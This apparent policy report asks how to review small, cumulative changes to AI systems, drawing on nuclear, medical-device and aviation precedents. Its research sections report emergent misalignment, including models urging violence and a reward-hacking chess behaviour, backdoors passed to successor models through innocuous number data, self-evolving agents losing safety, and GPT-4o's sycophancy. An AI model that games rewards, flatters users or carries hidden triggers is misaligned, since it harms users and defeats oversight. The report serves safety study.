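In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

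OpenAI researchers reproduced the result with varied data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. They tested the copies on 44 unrelated prompts and found that those trained on wrong answers had become broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers had not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtle errors, which a reviewer skimming the data could easily miss, did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

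This comparison is the best evidence against relying on size. The harmful and harmless datasets were equally large, so no threshold based on the number of examples or the amount of compute could have separated them.

Changing the reward had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with either a grader that rewarded accurate answers or one that rewarded inaccurate answers. Rewarding inaccuracy in a single field often produced misalignment outside it, especially in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Both graders were prompts given to a model, so a developer could probably turn one into the other by rewriting a few lines.

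The amount of bad data did matter. With the total held at 6,000 examples, training on health advice caused misalignment when a quarter of the advice was wrong, while code had to be three-quarters insecure to cause even a mild effect. A small change could also undo much of the damage. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, although on a wider set of tests some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level.

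### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that the model learned from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and found one that responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. On this account, training on wrong answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with that character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination.

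Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the data produced more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%.

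A developer can choose its criteria without settling this dispute, because on both accounts the outcome depends heavily on what the data teaches. Each account also suggests a check. Li and colleagues' distance measure could show, before any training, which topics a dataset is most likely to affect. The persona feature could give early warning during training, because it rose when only 5% of the data was bad, while the ordinary misalignment tests still read zero.

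Domingues and colleagues have since run the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible rate. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001, and the scores had no clear relationship to model size. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored near zero. However, they trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and Ministral lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score.

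Their results also show that a developer can easily mistake a large effect for a small one. The insecure code and one set of wrong maths answers each produced an average score of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that most earlier studies used. On the fuller tests, the code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the maths answers raised deception by 0.31.

### Traits that pass to a successor

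Removing harmful text from the data a model writes may not protect a successor trained on that data. In a 2025 study of subliminal learning, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both models came from the same starting model. The preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example.

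In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed a harmful trait, a tendency to cheat, from one model to another. The teacher was a copy of Qwen3.6-27B whose internal activity they had altered so that it hacked a chess game it could not win honestly. It wrote 100,000 number sequences, and they trained three fresh copies of the same model on them for ten passes. These students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from teachers altered in random directions, did so in at most 7.3%.

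The researchers also passed on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on about 90,000 of its number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. On average, the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names, so a test that used only male names would have missed the backdoor.

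In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which hold far more information than the numbers it wrote. With only the written numbers, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17%. Other transfers needed less data. Training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A similar dataset did not help a student from a different model family, although that student could learn the skill when trained on it directly.

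*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, a 2026 paper, explains why the starting model matters. A preference changes which numbers the teacher chooses, in an arbitrary way that depends on the teacher's internal structure. Only a student with a similar structure would turn that change back into the same preference. The paper concludes that the teacher and student must share their initial weights, but later experiments contradict this.

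In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students trained on the teacher's numbers preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did. The median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, the share fell to 19% and the median gain to 0.8 points. The later stages of training increasingly use another method, in which the student writes text and learns from the teacher's probabilities on it. With that method, sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage.

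If a developer trains a successor from the same starting model as its predecessor, even data that looks meaningless could pass on one of the predecessor's traits. Training the successor from scratch makes this much less likely but may not prevent it, particularly if the successor also learns from its predecessor's output probabilities.

Testing the predecessor is of limited help. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that stated a preference for bears at either the beginning or the end. The two groups were about equally biased, but the teachers whose documents stated the preference at the end passed on substantially more of it.

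### Agents that update themselves

An agent can also change without any new training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean an agent's self-improvement going wrong in unintended ways. The researchers tested agents that updated their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows to produce an answer).

In the memory experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software problems three times, writing down strategies that had helped. In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B to improve its coding. Neither experiment changed the models' weights. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code, and finally added a short safety instruction.

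| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The new workflow, which looked innocuous, made three separate attempts at each task, and a final step chose one. That step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was harmful.

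A single event may be enough to change how an agent with a memory behaves. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions after every tenth round. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to associate refunds with good ratings. Ten questions are too few to measure the drop precisely, but the logs are fairly convincing evidence of the cause. By contrast, models that trained on their own data lost safety gradually, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

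The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. Agents created and reused tools in unsafe ways in 65.5% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how much safety they had lost by updating themselves. The results on malicious code hidden in software found online are more useful. Agents rarely noticed the code, and the best of six models refused only 7.28% of the infected projects. When told to check for safety first, it refused 69%.

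The researchers chose small sets of tasks for these experiments, and in some they also wrote the agents' past experiences by hand. Others are now extending the work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 risk report, compares agents with and without accumulated experience. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists new tests, attacks and defences for agents' memories.

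### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, a modest update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

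OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

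The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before launch, and some said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

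OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. Afterwards, it concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early.

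A rule based on compute would probably not have covered this update, whereas a rule based on changes to reward would have required an independent review. The reviewer might still not have stopped the update, because the existing results looked good. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to ask what users reward with a thumbs-up, notice that flattery was an obvious answer, and insist on a test for it. The review process would also have had to give the testers' unease some formal weight.

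### Where size still works

Most small changes are probably harmless. In the experiments above, training on correct answers, or on numbers generated by an unaltered model, did little or no damage. To get their main results, the researchers had to choose bad data or deliberately corrupt a teacher model, and an ordinary edit to training code involves neither.

Several of the effects are also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment, and at first 40 safe examples seemed to cure it and even protect the model from further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the protection disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths, which is a reason to doubt quick cures as well as alarming results.

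*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the effect vanished when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model named wolves as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no instructions, close to the original 8.9%. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so "artifact" is too strong, but the effect is clearly unreliable.

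This fragility makes it hard for a developer to predict which small changes will matter, so it still isn't safe to ignore them. A behaviour that depends on the wording of an instruction may also be absent in testing but appear in use, where the instructions are different.

Size is still a reasonable guide to general capability. A model trained with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor will usually be much more capable, and Kaplan still considers compute very important despite his doubts about compute thresholds. In the experiments above, small modifications mostly changed how models behaved. When they added a skill, the student was always worse at it than its teacher. A developer should therefore keep size-based triggers for retesting dangerous abilities, but it can't use them to rule out a change in behaviour.

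Size also matters among changes of the same kind. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that misalignment usually increased as a model learned its narrow dataset more thoroughly. This would help a reviewer decide how closely to examine a doubtful batch of data, but it wouldn't help identify which batches are doubtful. Even chemistry answers that human readers had voted the best caused some broad misalignment, though less than the worst-rated answers.

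### Which changes to review by kind

The nuclear rule already combines both approaches, since only some of its criteria allow minimal increases. An AI developer could do the same by using size for most edits and requiring prior review of a few kinds however small they are:

- Changes to the reward. These include new graders, edits to a grader's prompt, and changes in how much weight each reward signal gets. The o3-mini and GPT-4o cases both support this criterion, and such edits are easy to identify.
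- Changes to the tests. A test that omits a behaviour can't detect a change in it, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, so removing a few questions could hide a serious problem. The criterion should also cover any step that selects among an agent's answers, since the selection step did the damage in the workflow experiment.
- New sources of training data written by a predecessor. The need is greatest when the successor has the same starting model or learns from the predecessor's probabilities.
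- Changes to what an agent may store and reuse. These include the rules for turning experience into strategies and permission to install outside software.

Models now write so much training data that approving every batch under the criterion for data could easily overwhelm reviewers. Reading the batches would also achieve little, since nobody could find a tendency to cheat at chess by looking at 100,000 lists of numbers. It makes more sense to review the source: which model wrote the data, what instructions and training that model had, and how the successor will learn from the data. A new source, or a significant change to an existing one, would then need approval. For this to work, the developer has to record which model produced each dataset.

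Memory needs a similar compromise. The refund that apparently corrupted the customer service agent would have looked like a routine entry in its notes, so reviewers should approve in advance the rules for using notes, and rely on regular retests of the agent to catch problems that individual notes cause.

Training settings are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules while training on risky financial advice, and none produced a meaningfully better-behaved model for the same amount of learning. This suggests that developers can be left to choose such schedules themselves. But in Nief and colleagues' experiments, the size of the LoRA adapter largely determined whether a preference passed to the student model at all. Until there is better evidence, a written self-assessment that compares behaviour before and after the change seems proportionate for these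 settings.

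## Small changes that add up

A developer that correctly sorts every change by size and kind is still judging changes one at a time. After a year of correct decisions, its system could be quite unlike the one its reviewers approved. The 40 edits to training code that together tripled efficiency are a harmless example of small changes compounding, but harmful changes compound in the same way. If 20 changes each make a failure 2% more likely, together they make it about 49% more likely, yet an engineer who examined any one of them might detect no increase.

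Whether anyone notices small changes adding up depends on the baseline. With a rolling baseline, the developer compares each change with the system as modified by all earlier changes. With a fixed baseline, the developer compares it with the last version that somebody independent reviewed, so all changes since then count together. The NRC uses a rolling baseline. In a 1999 notice, it told licensees to take earlier changes into account even before those changes appear in the updated safety report, so that decisions are based on complete and accurate information. This is sensible engineering, because a calculation based on a pump the plant has since replaced would be wrong, but it also means the comparison no longer includes the original plant.

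### Ten percent of what is left

The NRC defined "minimal" numerically only for radiation dose. In its 1998 proposal, it considered three definitions of a minimal increase: a flat 0.5 rem (a unit of radiation dose), a graduated scale, and 10% of the gap between the present calculated dose and the regulatory limit. It chose the third and added a cap. The new dose cannot exceed the guideline that NRC reviewers use for that type of accident, however small the increase. That guideline is often far below the regulatory limit.

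Each full step leaves 90% of the margin that was there before, so after *n* full steps the remaining margin is 0.9 to the power *n*. For a plant with a calculated thyroid dose of 25 rem, a limit of 300 and no lower guideline, this gives:

| Full steps taken | Share of margin left | Calculated dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25 rem |
| 1 | 90% | 52.5 rem |
| 2 | 81% | 77.3 rem |
| 7 | 48% | 168.5 rem |
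| 20 | 12% | 266.6 rem |

The permitted step shrinks as the dose approaches the limit, so no number of steps can cross it. But seven changes could still use up more than half the margin without anyone outside the company reviewing them in advance. Some commenters wanted to allow each change to use 20% of the remaining margin, which would have left only 21% of the original margin after seven changes. Under the flat 0.5 rem option, a plant would have needed 287 changes to reach the 168.5 rem that seven changes could reach under the rule.

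Where a lower guideline exists, it stops the process much sooner. For a fuel handling accident the guideline is 75 rem, so a plant starting at 25 rem reaches it on the second step. A plant already above its guideline has almost no room for further increases, although the NRC ignores differences of about 0.1 rem as calculation error. In its example, a plant at 77 rem may go to 77.1 without approval but not to 77.2. It is unclear from the example whether a plant that had moved to 77.1 could later add another 0.1.

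### Splitting and bundling

Another of the NRC's examples shows how much dividing a change into steps matters. A change raises the calculated thyroid dose from a fuel handling accident from 25 to 65 rem. The result is below the 75 rem guideline, but the licensee needs approval because the 40 rem increase exceeds 27.5 rem, which is 10% of the remaining 275.

This example is derived from the rule and is not the NRC's own. Suppose the licensee makes the same change in two parts. The first raises the dose from 25 to 52.5 rem, an increase of exactly 27.5, which passes. The margin is now 247.5 rem, so the next increase can be as large as 24.75. The second part raises the dose from 52.5 to 65 rem, an increase of 12.5, which also passes. The plant ends up at the same 65 rem as with a single change, but without NRC approval.

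The licensee could not do this if the two parts counted as one change. In 1998 the NRC said that changes count as one when they are interdependent, meaning that the first causes the second. For example, if a new ventilation fan needs a different filter to work, the fan and the filter belong in one evaluation. Commenters asked for a broader test that would also let a licensee evaluate changes together if they addressed the same problem or belonged to the same project. The NRC agreed with many of their ideas but left the details to later guidance. In its 2021 instructions to inspectors, the NRC kept the narrow test and said it expects separate evaluations unless the parts are linked and cannot be separated "for functional reasons". Two parts that work independently would apparently count as two changes, even if one team planned them together.

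The test is narrow because the NRC was mainly worried about the opposite trick, in which a licensee bundles a bad change with a good one. Suppose one modification raises the dose by 40 rem and an unrelated new filter lowers it by 20. Together they add 20 rem at a plant whose dose is already 25, which passes, but the first modification needs approval if it is evaluated separately. Installing the filter first lowers the dose to 5 rem and raises the permitted step to 29.5, so an increase of 40 is still too much. The inspectors' instructions also forbid trading between criteria, so a licensee cannot use a smaller dose to offset a more likely accident.

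Requiring changes to be reviewed separately discourages bundling, but makes it easier to split a large change into pieces that each stay under the threshold. Reviewing them only as a group has the opposite effect. Factory regulators have had the same problem with projects split to stay under air-pollution thresholds. The solution is probably to require each change to pass on its own and the whole group to pass together.

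The rolling baseline also gives licensees that expect to raise their dose later a reason to delay improvements. Commenters pointed out that an improvement can make a later change require approval. A plant at 50 rem may go to 55 without approval. If it first cuts its dose to 25, a later change to 55 is an increase of 30 rem and needs approval, even though the plant ends up at the same dose.

Total risk figures can also hide offsetting changes. The inspectors' instructions describe a change that makes an accident less frequent but a piece of equipment more likely to fail. Such a change might leave the estimated rate of core damage the same while clearly meeting one of the eight criteria. The NRC's July 2026 proposal could allow some of these changes, because it would let licensees use that rate as evidence for the first two criteria.

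For AI systems, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which combined several individually promising changes, is a warning against relying on separate evaluation alone.

### The cumulative report that the NRC dropped

In its 1998 proposal, under the heading "Cumulative Effect", the NRC expressed concern that several minimal changes could together produce an unacceptable result. As a remedy, it proposed a reporting duty. Whenever licensees updated their safety reports, they would have had to describe how each change had affected safety margins and the probability and consequences of accidents. NRC staff could then have tracked the cumulative effect.

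Many commenters called this requirement burdensome and unnecessary because minimal increases would be so small. They also objected to having to put numbers on increases in probability that they had judged only in words. The NRC accepted that the burden was not justified and left the requirement out of the final rule in 1999.

The industry's argument about numbers was reasonable, since nobody can add up 12 separate findings of "no more than minimal". Licensees also still had to include new dose calculations in their updates, so a reader could track the dose over time. But the decision left a gap in the criteria on accident frequency and equipment failure, which have no 10% rule, shrinking allowance or figure to track. Small increases could build up under those criteria with the least chance of anyone noticing.

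AI developers could avoid this gap with fairly little effort. They already run automated tests on most changes, so they have the numbers that nuclear licensees lacked. A script could keep a running total of how much each test's results have shifted since the last independent review.

### Hips, defibrillators and the 737 MAX

US medical device law lets a company sell many devices without a clinical trial if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That older device may have reached the market by comparison with a still older one, and so on. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced this chain for DePuy's ASR XL hip through 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. The oldest included designs that surgeons had since abandoned. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in 2010, after registry data showed that about 13%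 of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

High-risk devices such as pacemakers and implanted defibrillators need full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first, but their makers can then change them through supplements. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted these in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways*. From 1979 to 2012, the FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. About 37% of the supplements changed the device's design. From 2010 to 2012, only 23% of supplements in the class used for significant design changes included new data from patients.

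The counts show how much a device can change from the version originally tested, but not whether the changes made it worse. Many supplements were surely improvements. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, was approved through a supplement. Medtronic withdrew it in 2007 because it fractured too often.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case in aviation. Regulators certified the original 737 in 1967 and the MAX in 2017, as a derivative of it. The manufacturer of a derivative generally has to show that the changed parts, and the parts they affect, meet current standards, while the rest can stay on older ones. The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.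 MCAS activated wrongly in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people in total.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Information about the software was scattered across many documents, some of which had not been updated as the design changed. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have asked for further analysis if they had known the details. It recommended that regulators judge changes by their effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew.

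MCAS also had design flaws unrelated to accumulation, such as its reliance on a single sensor at a time. The case is good evidence for the narrower point that reviewers who see only the differences between two versions can miss a function that depends on several differences at once.

### Rules an agent writes for itself

The clearest evidence from AI is in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Its agents respond to failures by writing new rules for themselves, while the model's weights stay the same. A gate outside the agents' control determines which rules are kept. Where possible, the gate tests each new rule by replaying up to three past failures and up to two past successes. It keeps the rule only if a score on at least one failure improves by 0.05 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no score on any replayed case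 falls by 0.05 or more.

Across 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate rejected 1,062. It rejected 383 of those because of replay results. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure they were written for but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its target failure would have accepted all 211.

The 55% is a share of rejections, so the share of all proposals would be lower. The gate also accepted about 420 rules after replay, so roughly a quarter of the rules it decided by replay were fixes that did damage elsewhere. The true share could be higher, because two protected cases is a small sample and the researchers did not pick them for relevance to the new rule.

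Rejecting those rules did not fully solve the problem. In the first quarter of AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating apps, agents using GPT-5.6 Luna with the system had an average completion score 0.017 higher than the same agents without it. By the last quarter, their score was 0.016 lower, and the average number of active rules had risen from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate individually. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have competed for the model's attention or given it conflicting advice, but they could not tell which.

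The system had a safeguard for this situation, which replayed a collection of old cases with all the active rules in force. It missed the decline for reasons that would apply to many regression tests. The collection held only cases where something had gone wrong, while the decline was spread over ordinary tasks. The alarm triggered only when a single case fell by 0.05, and the actual losses were smaller. Replaying an old case may also fail to reproduce how an agent handles 70 rules in live use.

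The researchers had such data for five configurations, including this one. Three of the others improved over time. The fourth also declined, but it had only ten tasks and its number of rules stayed at seven. Each configuration ran with a single random seed. The system raised the completion score in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the gains were statistically clear. Accumulated rules therefore don't necessarily make an agent worse, but passing a test for each rule doesn't guarantee that the whole set will work well.

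### One percent, a hundred times

Testing errors also accumulate. Suppose a developer's check has a 1% chance of accepting a change it should reject. If the developer checks 100 such changes and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With a 5% error rate, a common standard in science, the chance is over 99%.

Errors in AI development may well not be independent, since the developer checks every change with the same test, which has the same blind spot each time. That lowers the chance of having any errors, but the expected number is still one per hundred changes. In the extreme case, a developer making a hundred changes would have a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 100 errors.

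The simplest correction is to divide a total error allowance among the tests. A developer that wants at most a 5% chance of any wrong acceptance in 100 changes can allow a 0.05% chance of error for each change. The 5% limit holds even if the errors are related, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

### Comparing with the first version, the latest or all of them

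Statisticians who study drug trials call gradual decline through a series of passed tests "bio-creep". A new drug may be approved if it is at most slightly worse than the current one, and the next drug if it is at most slightly worse than that. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic AI. They scored each model on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

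In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one of two measures and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from version to version. Each version was acceptable compared with the one before, but both measures had fallen by 1.25 points after two versions and by five after eight. A policy that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version consistently allowed this decline.

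A fixed baseline, which compares each proposal with the first version, would have stopped these small changes from adding up, but it did badly in a different simulation. There the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Once the approved model was well above its starting point, the fixed baseline let it lose most of what it had gained. That policy performed much like approving everything, and the rolling baseline had the best average performance of the policies tested there.

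Feng and colleagues propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. Comparisons with early versions catch a slow decline, and comparisons with later ones catch a sudden loss of recent gains. In their simulations, this method controlled bio-creep without greatly reducing the number of good updates approved.

An AI developer could do this by keeping a few earlier versions in working order and running them on the current tests. Fixed baselines also make slow decline easier to detect. Suppose a model handles 90% of 1,000 safety questions correctly, and each change lowers that score by half a percentage point. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such runs by about 1.3 points, so no single change would stand out. After ten changes the score is 85%, and comparing it with the original's would show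 a drop more than three times the typical chance difference.

The dose example works the same way. If the 10% allowance were measured from the last dose that the NRC had reviewed, the licensee could still go from 25 to 52.5 rem without approval. The second part would then count as an increase from 25 to 65 rem and need approval. But once a plant had used its allowance, even a trivial increase would need approval until the NRC completed a new review. A developer that made hundreds of changes a week could use its allowance in days.

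### A budget for errors

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof a Gödel machine needs for each change with a statistical test, and gives the system one error budget for its whole life. Test number *k* gets a share of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), because dividing the budget equally would require knowing the number of changes in advance. With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The shares never add up to more than the full budget, however many tests there are.

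The system must reserve its share of the budget before it sees the results, and a failed attempt still uses up that share. It therefore gains nothing by resubmitting a change until it passes by luck, and splitting one change into five uses five shares.

Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. By a formula from Wu and colleagues, a developer wanting a 90% chance of recognising a real gain of five percentage points needs about 9,500 paired comparisons for the first change, 14,700 for the tenth and 20,100 for the hundredth. If the amount of data is fixed, stricter tests miss more real gains. In one of their calculations, with at most 512 comparisons per change, the chance of recognising a ten-point gain was 29% at an ordinary 5% error rate and under 5% with the tenth change's share of the error budget.

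In each of the main experiment's 2,000 runs, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 40 rounds. When the program relied on a quick screening test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the budget, none did, but this took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% confirmation test for each change also produced no errors, needed fewer evaluations than the budget and ended with slightly better results. In a second set of experiments, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference, and it also rejected some useful changes.

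A confirmation test on fresh data seems to provide most of the benefit, and the lifetime budget adds a guarantee whose practical value is still unclear. In another experiment, an image classifier was trained in two steps. The second change looked 0.43 points better on development data, but the confirmation test found no gain, so the system kept the old version.

The guarantee covers only the objective the system measures, so an undetected loss of honesty would not count as an error. It also requires that the objective stay the same and that the agent be unable to tamper with the evaluator. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that earlier methods of this kind control errors only if the data comes from the same distribution throughout. AI developers keep changing what they use their models for, so they would rarely meet that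 condition for long.

Many worthwhile changes don't improve any score. A developer may want faster code or a cheaper model that is just as good, but "just as good" requires a tolerance, which again allows bio-creep, where small losses accumulate across versions. In that case the budget also has to cover comparisons with earlier versions.

A lifetime budget can also shrink until almost nothing passes, which statisticians call "alpha-death". Feng and colleagues avoid this by returning each test's share of the budget after a set number of rounds. Their simulations allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of about 15 rounds, which could mean two over 150 rounds. Another of their policies gives a developer more allowance when a new version proves better than the previous benchmark. It doesn't reward approvals alone, because a developer could collect those by switching back and forth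 between two equivalent models.

### Full re-evaluation and grouping by training run

None of these methods finds harm that the routine tests don't measure. To find such harm, a developer has to repeat the full evaluation from time to time, including expert testing and attempts to make the model misbehave. The amount of accumulated change is a better trigger for this than a six-month schedule. If each change may lower a safety test score by up to half a point and the developer can tolerate a total loss of five points, the full evaluation is due after ten such changes at the latest, however long they take.

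Grouping changes is easier for successors than for nuclear plants, because edits can be grouped by the training run that first uses them. A reviewer could treat everything that has changed since the last reviewed run as a single proposal, including edits that passed on their own months earlier. An agent would gain nothing by splitting a new grader into six harmless-looking edits, because all six would appear in the same comparison. To prevent bundling, the reviewer would also need results for each major part with the others left out. That could mean several smaller training runs, which would be too expensive to do for every edit.

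A deployed agent that updates its own memory or rules has no such natural break, so its developer has to create one. In the AppWorld case, a limit of 30 active rules, with a test on ordinary tasks before the agent could add more, would have prompted a check well before it reached 70. The number 30 is arbitrary, and a developer would have to find a reasonable limit by experiment. But a limit works without anyone having to predict which rule will do the damage, and in the AppWorld case the damage may not have come from any single rule.

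## When the operator judges its own changes

Whether a reviewer counts changes one at a time or together, someone has to describe accurately what each one does, and at a US nuclear plant that person works for the licensee. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), licensees perform about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year, or roughly 49,000 nationwide. The NRC could not repeat all that work, and a plant's engineers know their equipment better than a visiting inspector does.

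An operator that judges its own changes also has a reason to find that they need no review, because review can cause long delays. Southern California Edison, which ran the San Onofre nuclear plant, applied for licence amendments on two fairly narrow points in June 2008 and got them a year later, according to the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2015). The engineer who decides whether a change needs review usually works for the people who want the change.

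An assessor judging their own change may make an honest error, such as overlooking something or trusting a bad calculation. A second person with better information might catch that. The assessor may also settle each doubtful point in the way that avoids review, often sincerely. Clearer definitions help with this, as does an assessor who gains nothing from the answer. Finally, the assessor may know that the change needs review and hide it. To detect concealment, a reviewer needs evidence that the assessor doesn't control.

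### New steam generators at San Onofre

San Onofre's two reactors each had two steam generators, which are large heat exchangers. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them, and the steam drives a turbine. The tube walls also keep the radioactive water in. By the 2000s the original tubes were corroding and wearing out, so Edison ordered replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Work started on Unit 2 in 2009 and on Unit 3 in 2010. The NRC gives completion dates of January 2010 for Unit 2 and January 2011 for Unit 3. The project cost $670 million, according to KPBS's *Inspector Faults Regulator On San Onofre Nuclear Plant Review*.

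Edison planned from the outset to avoid prior review. Engineers from Edison and Mitsubishi called this the project's "major premise" in *Improving like for like RSGs* (replacement steam generators), published in Nuclear Engineering International. They therefore had to design the new generators as an "in-kind" replacement, matching the old ones in form, fit and function. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, later quoted a specification that required the supplier to provide an engineering evaluation "justifying" replacement without prior approval, so Edison had in effect set the conclusion before the evaluation was done.

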